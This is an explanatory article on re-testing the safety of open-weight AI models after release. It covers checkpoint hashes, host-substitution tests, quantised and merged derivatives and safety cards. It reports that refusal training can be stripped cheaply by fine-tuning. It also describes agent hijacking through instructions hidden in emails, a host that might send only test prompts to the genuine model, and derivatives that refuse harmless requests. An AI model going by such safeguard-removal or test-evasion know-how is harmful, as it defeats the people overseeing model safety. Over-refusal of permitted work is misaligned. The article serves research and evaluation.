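# Re-testing the Safety of Open-Weight AI Models After Release

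## What can change after a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. Around the time of release, the developer or an outside body often tests what harm the model could help with and how reliably it refuses to help. People keep citing those results long afterwards, while companies build new services on the model, other developers retrain it, and attackers look for new ways around its protections. Re-testing means testing the model again after release to find out whether the earlier results still hold.

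A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about 117 billion weights. The download is 61 gibibytes, and the model runs on a single high-end graphics processor. One exact set of saved weights is called a checkpoint. Anyone can confirm that two copies of a checkpoint match by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from the files that differ if even one bit of the files differs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, most open-weight models are not fully open source because their developers don't release the training code and data.

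People with a copy of the weights on their own hardware can run the model offline, study its internals, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training, and people can share the modified model. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or editing a released checkpoint.

Many users send requests to a host instead of handling the files themselves. A host is a company or person who runs the weights and offers access to them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts on the platform AI Ping in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

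### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights. The main example is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Whoever hosts the model can also run system-level safeguards around it, such as filters on user inputs or model outputs, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans.

The distinction explains the title of OpenAI's document. OpenAI called it a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems, and it warned that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's own services. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a user with the files can trivially switch them off. Refusal training does travel with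 the file. Even so, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Testers therefore have to decide which set of protections to test. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with those of closed American models. CAISI left the closed models' system-level safeguards on, as they are for the public. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with nothing added, as a person who downloaded the model would. This setup fairly represents self-hosting but not Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not query. CAISI cautions that tests run through a host could give different results, especially on safeguards.

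### What changes, and who can see it

A hosted model's name refers to a system with several parts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists these parts, including the weights, system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text), tools, filters, inference settings and hardware. A host can change any of them while keeping the same name. An outsider sees only the model's answers and whatever the host discloses. The table lists the changes most relevant to a safety result.

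| What can change | Who can change it | Who can see that it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted filters | Each host, on its own service; people running their own copy can leave filters out | The host; outsiders can only infer it from what gets through |
| System prompt | The host, the builder of an application, or anyone running their own copy | Whoever wrote it, and others only if the writer publishes it |
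| Numerical precision | The host or anyone running a copy; the developer, by publishing a compressed version | The host; outsiders if the host discloses the format |
| Official new checkpoints | The developer | Everyone, in the public repository; a host's customers may not know which checkpoint the host has loaded |
| Third-party fine-tunes | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Everyone, if the maker publishes the derivative; otherwise only the maker and those who receive it |
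| Tools attached to the model | The host or the builder of an application | Whoever attached them; users see some of it in the answers |

New official checkpoints are the easiest change to spot. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, keeps a version history for each repository, so readers can see what changed. Old checkpoints can stay in use after new ones are released. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B still received requests after later Qwen releases. They suggest this is because teams stay with a version they have already checked and tuned for their application, although their data cannot establish the cause.

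Changes in numerical precision are harder to track. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version. To check that the compression had done no serious damage, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. The matching scores are good evidence that the two versions have similar abilities, but much weaker evidence that they refuse the same requests.

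Attached tools can change what a model can do without changing its weights. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to work with or without a web browser and a tool for running code. It also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of their training data. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model trained on filtered data can still use information it encounters during a task. (The social enterprise Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which releases its own models.) Test results for gpt-oss without a browser therefore may not hold when it has one.

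To measure how often hosts make unannounced changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tracked 189 hosted endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one host) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible next pieces of text. They counted a large, sudden shift in those probabilities as a suspected change. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one for every 14 months of tracking an endpoint, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. That high share is partly due to the sample, since companies that mainly host open-weight models ran about four fifths of the endpoints.

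The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and many of the shifts may not have affected safety. When the researchers asked four companies what had happened, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Outsiders can therefore sometimes learn that a hosted model has changed without learning what changed.

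### What a safety test measures

Safety testers measure a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Safeguards determine what the model, or the system around it, refuses or blocks. How often a model refuses requests does not by itself show how dangerous its capabilities are.

Refusals also make capability harder to measure. The nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a cyber benchmark on the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI handled this by using versions of the closed American models without system-level safeguards to measure capability, and versions with them to measure the safeguards.

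A capability score depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, computing power or training. In mid-2026, AISI placed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It said its setup probably understated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly because it had not tuned the tests to them. Tse and colleagues want testers to go much further. In their view, the capability that matters for an open-weight model is whatever a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning, because having the weights lets such a group try this.

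Safeguard results depend just as much on what the tester asks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop software exploits step by step without the malicious framing. SaferAI also recorded no refusals on its own offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the model gives the help requested. If a tester sends 200 such requests and the model helps with 30, the rate is 15%. The rate can rise without any change to the weights if the tester tries each request ten times and counts a success when any attempt works. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, the rate would rise to 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 80%. The actual rise is usually smaller because attempts at the same request tend to succeed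 or fail together.

Test results also depend on how success is judged. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites earlier work that found no consensus on how to judge success, and other work in which the success rate varied with the number of attempts, the model's configuration and the wording of prompts. CAISI measured full compliance separately from the amount of relevant detail in an answer. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get past refusals, often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so a count of compliant answers alone would have been a poor measure of how much help an attacker received.

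Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't meaningfully comparable. Their argument applies to re-testing, which compares new results with old ones.

### A fixed file and a result that ages

In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount. Casper and colleagues contrast that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers found a serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected checkpoint, but it could not change the copies already on other people's machines. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of release that it could neither add protections later nor revoke access.

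Some weaker measures can still slow the spread of a harmful model. Sharing platforms can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also recommends offering a safer replacement so that the harmful model becomes obsolete sooner. These measures don't alter existing copies, and a fix works only where the people running the model choose to install it.

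Published weights do not change, so the same checkpoint, with the same settings and requests, should behave as it did when it was first tested, apart from random variation. But hardly anyone reads a safety result that narrowly. Readers take it to mean that the model is hard to misuse, which depends on what attacks people have invented since the test, how much fine-tuning now costs, and what the readers' own host is actually running.

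In August 2025, OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's "High" thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber capability, even after OpenAI had fine-tuned it adversarially with its own training technology. The weights have not changed since, but the conclusion also depended on the training methods and data that OpenAI had at the time, and those keep improving for everyone.

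Safety test results for a downloadable model can go out of date even if the file does not change, and if a new test finds a problem, no one can repair every copy. Hosts can add filters, users can switch to another checkpoint, and the developer can make its next model safer. Whether re-testing is worth the expense depends on how many people can act on the results.

### How re-testing differs from other checks

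Testing before release can inform the developer's decision about whether to publish the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.ai could have withheld the weights if the partners had found something alarming. Independent testers often start after release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, is dated 22 days after the model's release. An assessment like that becomes the baseline for any re-test.

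Monitoring users means watching what people do with a model. Hosts can do this for their own traffic, but nobody can do it for private copies. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, but admit that these do not close the gap. Re-testing requires only the weights and the means to run them, so it is possible even where monitoring is not. Some writers use "monitoring" more broadly. NIST (2026), for example, includes field studies and incident monitoring under post-deployment monitoring.

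Incident reporting starts from something that has already happened, whereas re-testers look for flaws. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has caused harm. A report that a hosted model gave dangerous help is a good reason to re-test. Re-testing the bare checkpoint can then help show whether the fault is in the weights, and so in every copy, or only in how one host set the model up.

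## Which version a safety result applies to

Anyone relying on a safety result needs to know exactly what the tester ran, and a model's name is too vague to identify it. Li and colleagues distinguish claims about a family of models (DeepSeek), a named variant (DeepSeek-R1-0528) and a single checkpoint. A safety test produces evidence about a checkpoint. Public dashboards and catalogues often don't separate these levels, so readers can easily assume that a result for one DeepSeek checkpoint applies to the whole family.

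A model's name can also be reassigned to a different model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for its closed model Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses revealed it. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats requesting a model by a name that can be reassigned as a programming fault, because weights, prompts and safety filters can then change without notice. It recommends requesting a fixed, dated version and logging it.

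Downloaded models have a milder form of the same problem, because a repository keeps its name when its owner replaces its files. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted about 1.28 million changes, to files of all kinds, across 52,227 repositories. Few of these changes appeared as a version number in the model's name. Developers who publish in two places can also update one copy but not the other. In 2020, the Hugging Face page of AraBERT, an Arabic language model, went more than four months without an update to its weights or documentation. According to *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025), people who downloaded the model there during that time had no indication that corrections existed on GitHub.

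### What a test record should hold

For testing purposes, two copies of a model are the same if their weight files have the same cryptographic hash. But two tests examined the same system only if everything else that affects the answers also matched. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down what a host promises when it advertises a model: the family, version, numerical precision, text-generation settings, and interface behaviour, such as how it formats tool calls. A safety tester also has to record the safeguards and the test itself.

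The table applies this to the July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 by CAISI.

| What to record | Why it matters | What CAISI's report gives |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Identifies the exact weights | No hash or repository version; only the model's name and Hugging Face as the source |
| Precision | A compressed copy may behave differently | FP8, an 8-bit format |
| Prompt template | Marks where the instructions, the user's text and the answer begin | No separate description |
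| System prompt | Standing instructions can make a model more or less cautious | The developer's recommendation |
| Sampling settings | Control how much answers vary between attempts | The developer's recommendations, without the values |
| Filters | Can block requests that the model would answer | None added |
| Host | May add or change any of the above | CAISI's own cloud servers, with the types of processor |
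| Date | Shows which attacks the tester could have known about | Report dated 8 July 2026 |
| Version of the test | New questions or a new grader can move the score | A description of each test, without version numbers |

Small changes in test settings can visibly affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so the model would seem to have got worse at mathematics if a later tester left it out.

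This is a careful record by the standards of the field, but without a hash, a re-tester could not tell from the report alone which file CAISI had run if Z.ai later replaced a file in its repository. "Developer-recommended" settings have the same weakness, because the developer can change the recommendation. A few extra lines giving the hash and the exact settings would fix both problems. The private question sets are a harder problem because only CAISI can repeat its safeguard tests exactly.

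### What CAISI found, and for which deployments

In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused cyber requests unevenly. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a calendar event. It tried the most effective ones from a set of 31 public attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to take more attempts to hijack than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones, but the search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

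These findings apply most directly to someone who downloads the 8-bit version, keeps Z.ai's recommended settings and adds no filters. They probably also apply to the 16-bit version, although CAISI did not compare refusals between the two. They give at most a first estimate for hosted services, including Z.ai's own, because CAISI queried none of them.

The findings do not cover modified copies either, because every model CAISI tested still had its model-level safeguards. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound because they measure how easily a person can misuse the model through prompts alone. They are useful to a company worried about what its customers might type, but much less useful for judging what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

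### Quantised copies, merges and new filters

A quantised copy has different files from the original, so by the hash rule it is a different checkpoint, but its ancestry is usually easy to establish. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares small samples of two models' weights and gives a similarity score, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

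Close weights do not guarantee the same behaviour, however. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantised copies in public registries that do not work at all, and it cites research in which quantisation could be made to trigger malicious behaviour. A reasonable policy is to treat the original's safety result as provisional for a quantised copy until someone has repeated at least the refusal tests on it. (A different hash does not always mean different weights. Repackaging the same numbers in another file format changes the hash too, so a mismatch calls for an explanation before it calls for a new test.)

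A merge blends the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tuned versions of the same base. It has no single parent whose safety result it could inherit. Bin Adil and Aamir show that an outsider can often work out what went into it, because most merging methods compute each new weight as roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights:

*y* ≈ α<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, with α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> = 1

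Here *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the parents' weights at the same positions, and the α's are the parents' shares. Least squares can estimate the shares because there are only a few of them and about half a million sampled positions. The shares must be constrained to sum to one, because parents with a common base are almost identical and the fit fails otherwise. The constraint makes the calculation depend only on the differences that fine-tuning made, which are nearly unrelated to each other. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates came within 0.011 of the true shares.

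The method has a narrow margin for error. Adding a second parent to the fit reduces the unexplained remainder by about 40% for a merge that was later fine-tuned, but also by about 25% for an ordinary fine-tune that isn't a merge. The tool reports a merge only when the reduction is at least 30%. A merge needs its own safety test even if its recipe is known exactly, because an equal blend of two models' weights does not necessarily have a refusal rate halfway between theirs.

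A host can also change the safety filter while leaving the checkpoint unchanged. Facchini gives an example from a closed model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic redeployed on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Any host of an open-weight model can do the same. Results for the bare checkpoint still hold after such a change, but results for the service do not, even if the new filter is stricter. The host may use the same name for the checkpoint and the service, so the record has to state which one the tester examined.

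### Checking what a host is running

A host may also serve something other than the weights it advertises. Customers cannot hash files they never receive, but they can run an open-weight model's published weights elsewhere and compare the answers. The comparison has to be statistical because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier research showing that this harmless variation causes simple output checks to fail.

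Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the host and from the published weights. They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they agree, and then compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

In this formula, *p* and *p*′ are answers from the published weights, *q* and *q*′ are answers from the host, *k* is the similarity score and E is an average. If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, answers should resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, so the distance should be near zero. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting a change such as quantisation or watermarking. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code when the test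 prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 differed from Meta's weights, even though they accepted a match at either full or half precision. Some answers were further from the reference than those of an entirely different model would have been. Each check cost less than a dollar. (Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.)

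In a more recent check, in August 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent compared six third-party services offering DeepSeek models with DeepSeek's own service. They sent each service 600 short requests, repeating 12 fixed prompts. All six differed from DeepSeek's service, which matched itself, as it should. This result is not evidence that hosts have become less faithful since 2024, because the models, reference and statistical test all differed from those in the earlier check. The researchers also used DeepSeek's service as the reference, rather than a copy of the weights that they had hashed and run themselves.

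Wu and colleagues found little connection between the size of these differences and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A host can therefore get a normal benchmark score even when its answers differ measurably from the reference. This is another reason not to read too much into the matching scores CAISI obtained for its copy of GLM-5.2, one of which was on GPQA-Diamond.

Like the hourly tracking of hosted endpoints, these methods can reveal a difference but not its cause. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a test's ability to detect lower precision depends on the model and the prompts. *Token Arena* (2026), which scores hosts on how closely they match the developer's own service, penalises only undisclosed differences, so a host that labels its model "FP8" is not penalised for using that precision. A dishonest host could also recognise the test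 prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot catch a host that does this perfectly.

These studies did not measure refusals either. If a host fails such a check, the difference may be harmless, so the tester should run the safety test on that host. Testers can more reasonably apply the results for the published weights to a host that passes, as long as they also know what system prompt and filters it uses.

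### How model hubs track ancestry

Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. An owner can name the parent model in a field called "base_model", but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. They cite earlier research in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of models had a model card, the page that describes a model.

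Researchers who want a family tree therefore have to piece it together. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) checks a model's tags first and then a series of other fields, because no single field is complete. The text of the model card also helps. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), picking the first model mentioned in a derivative's card gave the right parent in 54% of 2,055 test cases.

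Comparing models' weights can identify a model's parent without relying on what owners write. Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 15 real models, and it identified the correct parent of all 13 derivatives with no false matches. The test was small, and they warn that someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat methods of this kind. The tool also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, because no weights pass from one to the other.

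These gaps matter most when a re-test finds a fault in a widely used base model. Models derived from it may share the fault, but anyone searching the hub for them will miss those whose owners did not list the base model.

### A safety card for one checkpoint

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes documentation that states its own limits. Chae and colleagues surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had safety-specific content. The second figure is probably too high, since the survey's safety keywords include ordinary words such as "environment" and "availability". Chae and colleagues also complain that safety sections often give general warnings without explaining what was tested.

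Their alternative is a "safety card" that records a model's ancestry, its safety training, and how it behaved in testing. According to the template, the safety properties on the card apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. Any fine-tuning requires at least a spot check of the main safety scenarios, while merging, distillation and further alignment training require a new safety evaluation.

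Tying the card to one checkpoint is right, and it would stop developers from copying a parent model's safety claims onto an untested derivative. But the template's identity section asks for a name and version, which are less precise than a file hash. The redistribution rule is also too broad if it covers exact copies, because a mirror with the same hash needs no new test of its weights. The larger problem is that Chae and colleagues propose the card as a voluntary measure, so despite its "must", there is little to make an anonymous developer who uploads a fine-tune comply. They suggest that platforms could encourage compliance, for example with badges or better visibility for well-documented models.

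### When an audit of a hosted model expires

Users of hosted models depend on the provider to keep the tested version available. In November 2026 Facchini published a study of how long fairness audits of such models stay accurate. Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founders' names, genders and universities. The study used 248,400 requests, sent in rounds in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

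Only one of the four models from the first round was still available under the same name a year later. The providers had retired two, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. The remaining model was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is supposed to stay fixed. Given identical prompts, it showed a different overall pattern across nine measured biases. Its preference for graduates of elite universities, for example, fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. No single bias changed significantly under the strictest test, so the evidence for a change is the overall pattern. A repeat five weeks later did not detectably differ from the second round, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the change.

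The preference for elite graduates appeared in all 16 runs across the five providers, but newer models expressed it differently. When DeepSeek's successor model funded a start-up, it gave elite founders about €9,400 more than others, down from €30,400 for the old model. But the gap between how often it funded elite founders and how often it funded others rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Facchini concludes that a bias can persist across a whole class of models, even though the evidence for it applies only to one model on one date and becomes outdated.

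Providers decide when that happens. Facchini read the public documents of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. Promised and actual notice could be compared in only two cases. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of six, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance.

Facchini recommends four routines for organisations that use such models:

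- Use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request.
- Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed system fingerprint as a reason to audit again.
- Audit the decision itself as well as the amount, since a bias can move from one to the other.
- Keep the prompt, its version and the scoring rules, so that a change in the test does not look like a change in the model.

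The study has limits even as a fairness audit. Facchini cannot tell what changed in the system served as GPT-4.1, did not log which model answered in 2025, and worked out the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The size of the changes can't be used to estimate how fast refusals drift. The routines are easier to apply to safety testing, because a tester who relies on a hosted model faces the same unannounced changes. The third routine would then mean measuring how useful a harmful answer is as well as whether the model refused.

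Facchini excludes open-weight models that an organisation runs itself, since the organisation then controls when the model changes. Open weights also let testers repeat a test on a hosted model after the host withdraws it. Once Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, outsiders could no longer repeat the 2025 audit on it. But anyone who had saved the weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 could still run the model after Together AI withdrew it, and could confirm that it was the same checkpoint if the original record included a hash.

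## How third-party changes affect tested safety

A popular open-weight model soon has more derivatives than anyone could test. In January 2026, Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B had 845 fine-tunes, 617 adapters (files of extra weights that load on top of the original), 230 quantised copies and 25 merges on Hugging Face, according to *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). Strictly speaking, a safety test of the original model does not cover any of these derivatives.

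Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a pre-release test is a poor guide to derivatives even on a looser reading. After the tested model is released, outsiders can remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars, and nobody has to test the result before people use it. The models in use therefore drift away from the one that passed, and Toh and Jain expect the drift to grow with each generation of derivatives. They ran no experiments and give no evidence that the drift will grow, but the evidence that safety training can be removed cheaply is solid.

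This argument holds for refusals but is too strong for capability, because most modifications leave a model's knowledge roughly unchanged. The effect on refusals depends on who modifies the model and why. Some people remove safeguards deliberately, others weaken them by accident while training the model for something harmless, and a few try to restore them.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much a model's safeguards are holding back. They begin with its effective dangerous capability, meaning how well it can give accurate, usable help in response to harmful requests. They estimate this by multiplying two scores:

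effective dangerous capability = capability score × compliance rate

The safety gap is this figure for the model without its safeguards, minus the same figure for the model as released.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions on a hazardous subject correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its effective capability is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Someone then removes the safeguards, and the model complies with 90% of harmful requests while its accuracy stays at 60%. Its effective capability is now 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the safety gap is 0.51. Suppose the developer's next model answers 80% of the questions correctly and has the same compliance rates. Its effective capability is 0.04 as released and 0.72 without safeguards, so the gap is 0.68. Testing only the released models would show an increase of 0.01 in effective capability and miss the increase of 0.18 without safeguards.

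The toolkit is free software that removes a model's safeguards by either of two established methods and tests the model before and after. The capability score comes from nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The software reads the probability the model assigns to each option, so refusals do not lower the score. The compliance rate comes from 1,111 openly harmful questions, with another AI model judging the answers. A short trivia quiz checks whether removing the safeguards has damaged the model in other ways.

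Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The table gives the Llama results for biology. The gap shown is for deliberately removing the safeguards by fine-tuning, the only removal method that worked at every model size.

| Llama 3 model | Capability score, as released | Compliance, as released | Compliance after deliberate removal | Safety gap | Compliance after harmless fine-tuning |
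|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 2% | 58% | 0.32 | 26–34% |
| 3B | 0.66 | 3% | 70% | 0.45 | 64–66% |
| 8B | 0.73 | 0% | 73% | 0.53 | 74–86% |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 18% | 78% | 0.49 | 66–77% |
| 405B | 0.85 | 3% | 80% | 0.65 | 60–77% |

Removing the safeguards barely changed the capability scores. This is the main reason to think that a release test is informative about derivatives, provided it measured capability as well as refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between models with and without safeguards widens with model size. The results in the table mostly fit this conclusion, but the gap dips at 70B, where the released model already complied with 18% of requests and so had fewer refusals to remove.

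A small gap does not mean that a model is safe. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a gap of only about 0.03 in biology because it already complied with 75% of harmful requests before any safeguards were removed. The gap was negative for the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B because the fine-tuning meant to remove its safeguards made it both less accurate and less compliant. Since the gap measures only the effect of the safeguards, effective capability without them is a better guide to how dangerous a derivative could be.

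That figure is a rough proxy. It combines a model's accuracy on harmless quiz questions with how often it answers different, harmful ones, and a model that gets textbook questions right may still give poor practical help. Guessing on a four-option quiz also scores 25%, so a model that only guessed and never refused would get 0.25 instead of zero. The comparison between model sizes is more trustworthy than any single value.

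### Deliberate removal

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate removal much more widely. It applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and modification. It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a damaged model that agrees to everything is of little use to an attacker. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 after its most harmful modification. In a few preliminary runs, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were no harder to modify.

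Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained specifically to resist such attacks. The most resistant one lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its general-knowledge score before any attack was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version, a loss few developers would accept.

People also remove safeguards outside laboratories. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since it was released, and Hugging Face offers thousands of such versions of advanced models. There is little point in testing whether each version refuses harmful requests, since its maker has usually said that it won't. It is more important to test how much it can do.

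Keeping hazardous material out of the training data may last longer than refusal training, because the knowledge is then missing, not just hidden. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment with 6.9-billion-weight models trained on data without biological-risk content. After fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) of the missing material, they still scored well below an unfiltered model. But no defence in the experiment withstood fine-tuning combined with looking up information.

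### Accidental loss

The last column of the table on Llama models is harder to explain. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned each model on either 50 or 1,000 examples in which every answer was safe and many were refusals of harmful requests. The 8B model went from almost never complying with harmful biology requests to complying with 74% or 86% of them. Someone training a model on data like this would have no reason to suspect that its refusals had gone. Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful while reducing their abilities only slightly, though deliberate attacks made them more harmful still.

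Both teams made their own derivatives, but Han and Takahashi, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested ones that other people had published. They collected 2,688 derivatives of the four base models with 1–2 billion weights that had the most fine-tunes on Hugging Face. They narrowed these to 1,298 with a keyword search for terms about fine-tuning and safety, then used an AI model to check each one's model card. It classified 147 of the 1,298 (11%) as documenting a safety-related aim or measure. That figure may overstate the attention paid to safety, because Han and Takahashi's list of safety notes includes the statement that a model's refusals have been removed.

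Researchers hand-picked a varied set of models from the best-documented model cards in two of the four families, then compared each model with the original chat version on 15 public benchmarks. The safety score runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning fewer harmful answers. The Llama group averaged 4.9 points below the original, while the Qwen3 group averaged 0.7 points above it. Across four derivatives of each of two larger models, the average rose by 1.4 points in one family and fell by 2.3 in the other.

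One of the eight models in the Llama average is Meta's own base model from before its chat and safety training, so it is an ancestor rather than a derivative. Without it, the average loss in safety falls to about 3.1 points, and the loss on a separate cyber-misuse score falls from 4.8 points to 0.6. Most of the remaining safety loss comes from one fine-tune, which lost 14 points.

That fine-tune was trained on data from a content-safety dataset. By contrast, a model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 2 points. This is surprising, since the same general approach raised compliance in the toolkit's 1B model from 2% to 67%. Perhaps the maker did it badly, or the test was too coarse to detect the change. The original Llama model scored only 56 out of 100 on safety, so its score had less room to drop. Every model also received standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests,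 which may have hidden some of the damage. The scoring was also noisy, with all three AI judges agreeing on only 22% of answers.

The laboratory results show that harmless fine-tuning can destroy refusals, while the Hugging Face sample suggests that in small published models the loss is usually modest but varies widely. Han and Takahashi say that a sample chosen this way cannot give the rate for all derivatives. In their sample, general ability declined most consistently, falling by more than 9 points in both small model families. The Qwen3 derivatives also refused many more harmless requests than the original did.

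### Adding safeguards back

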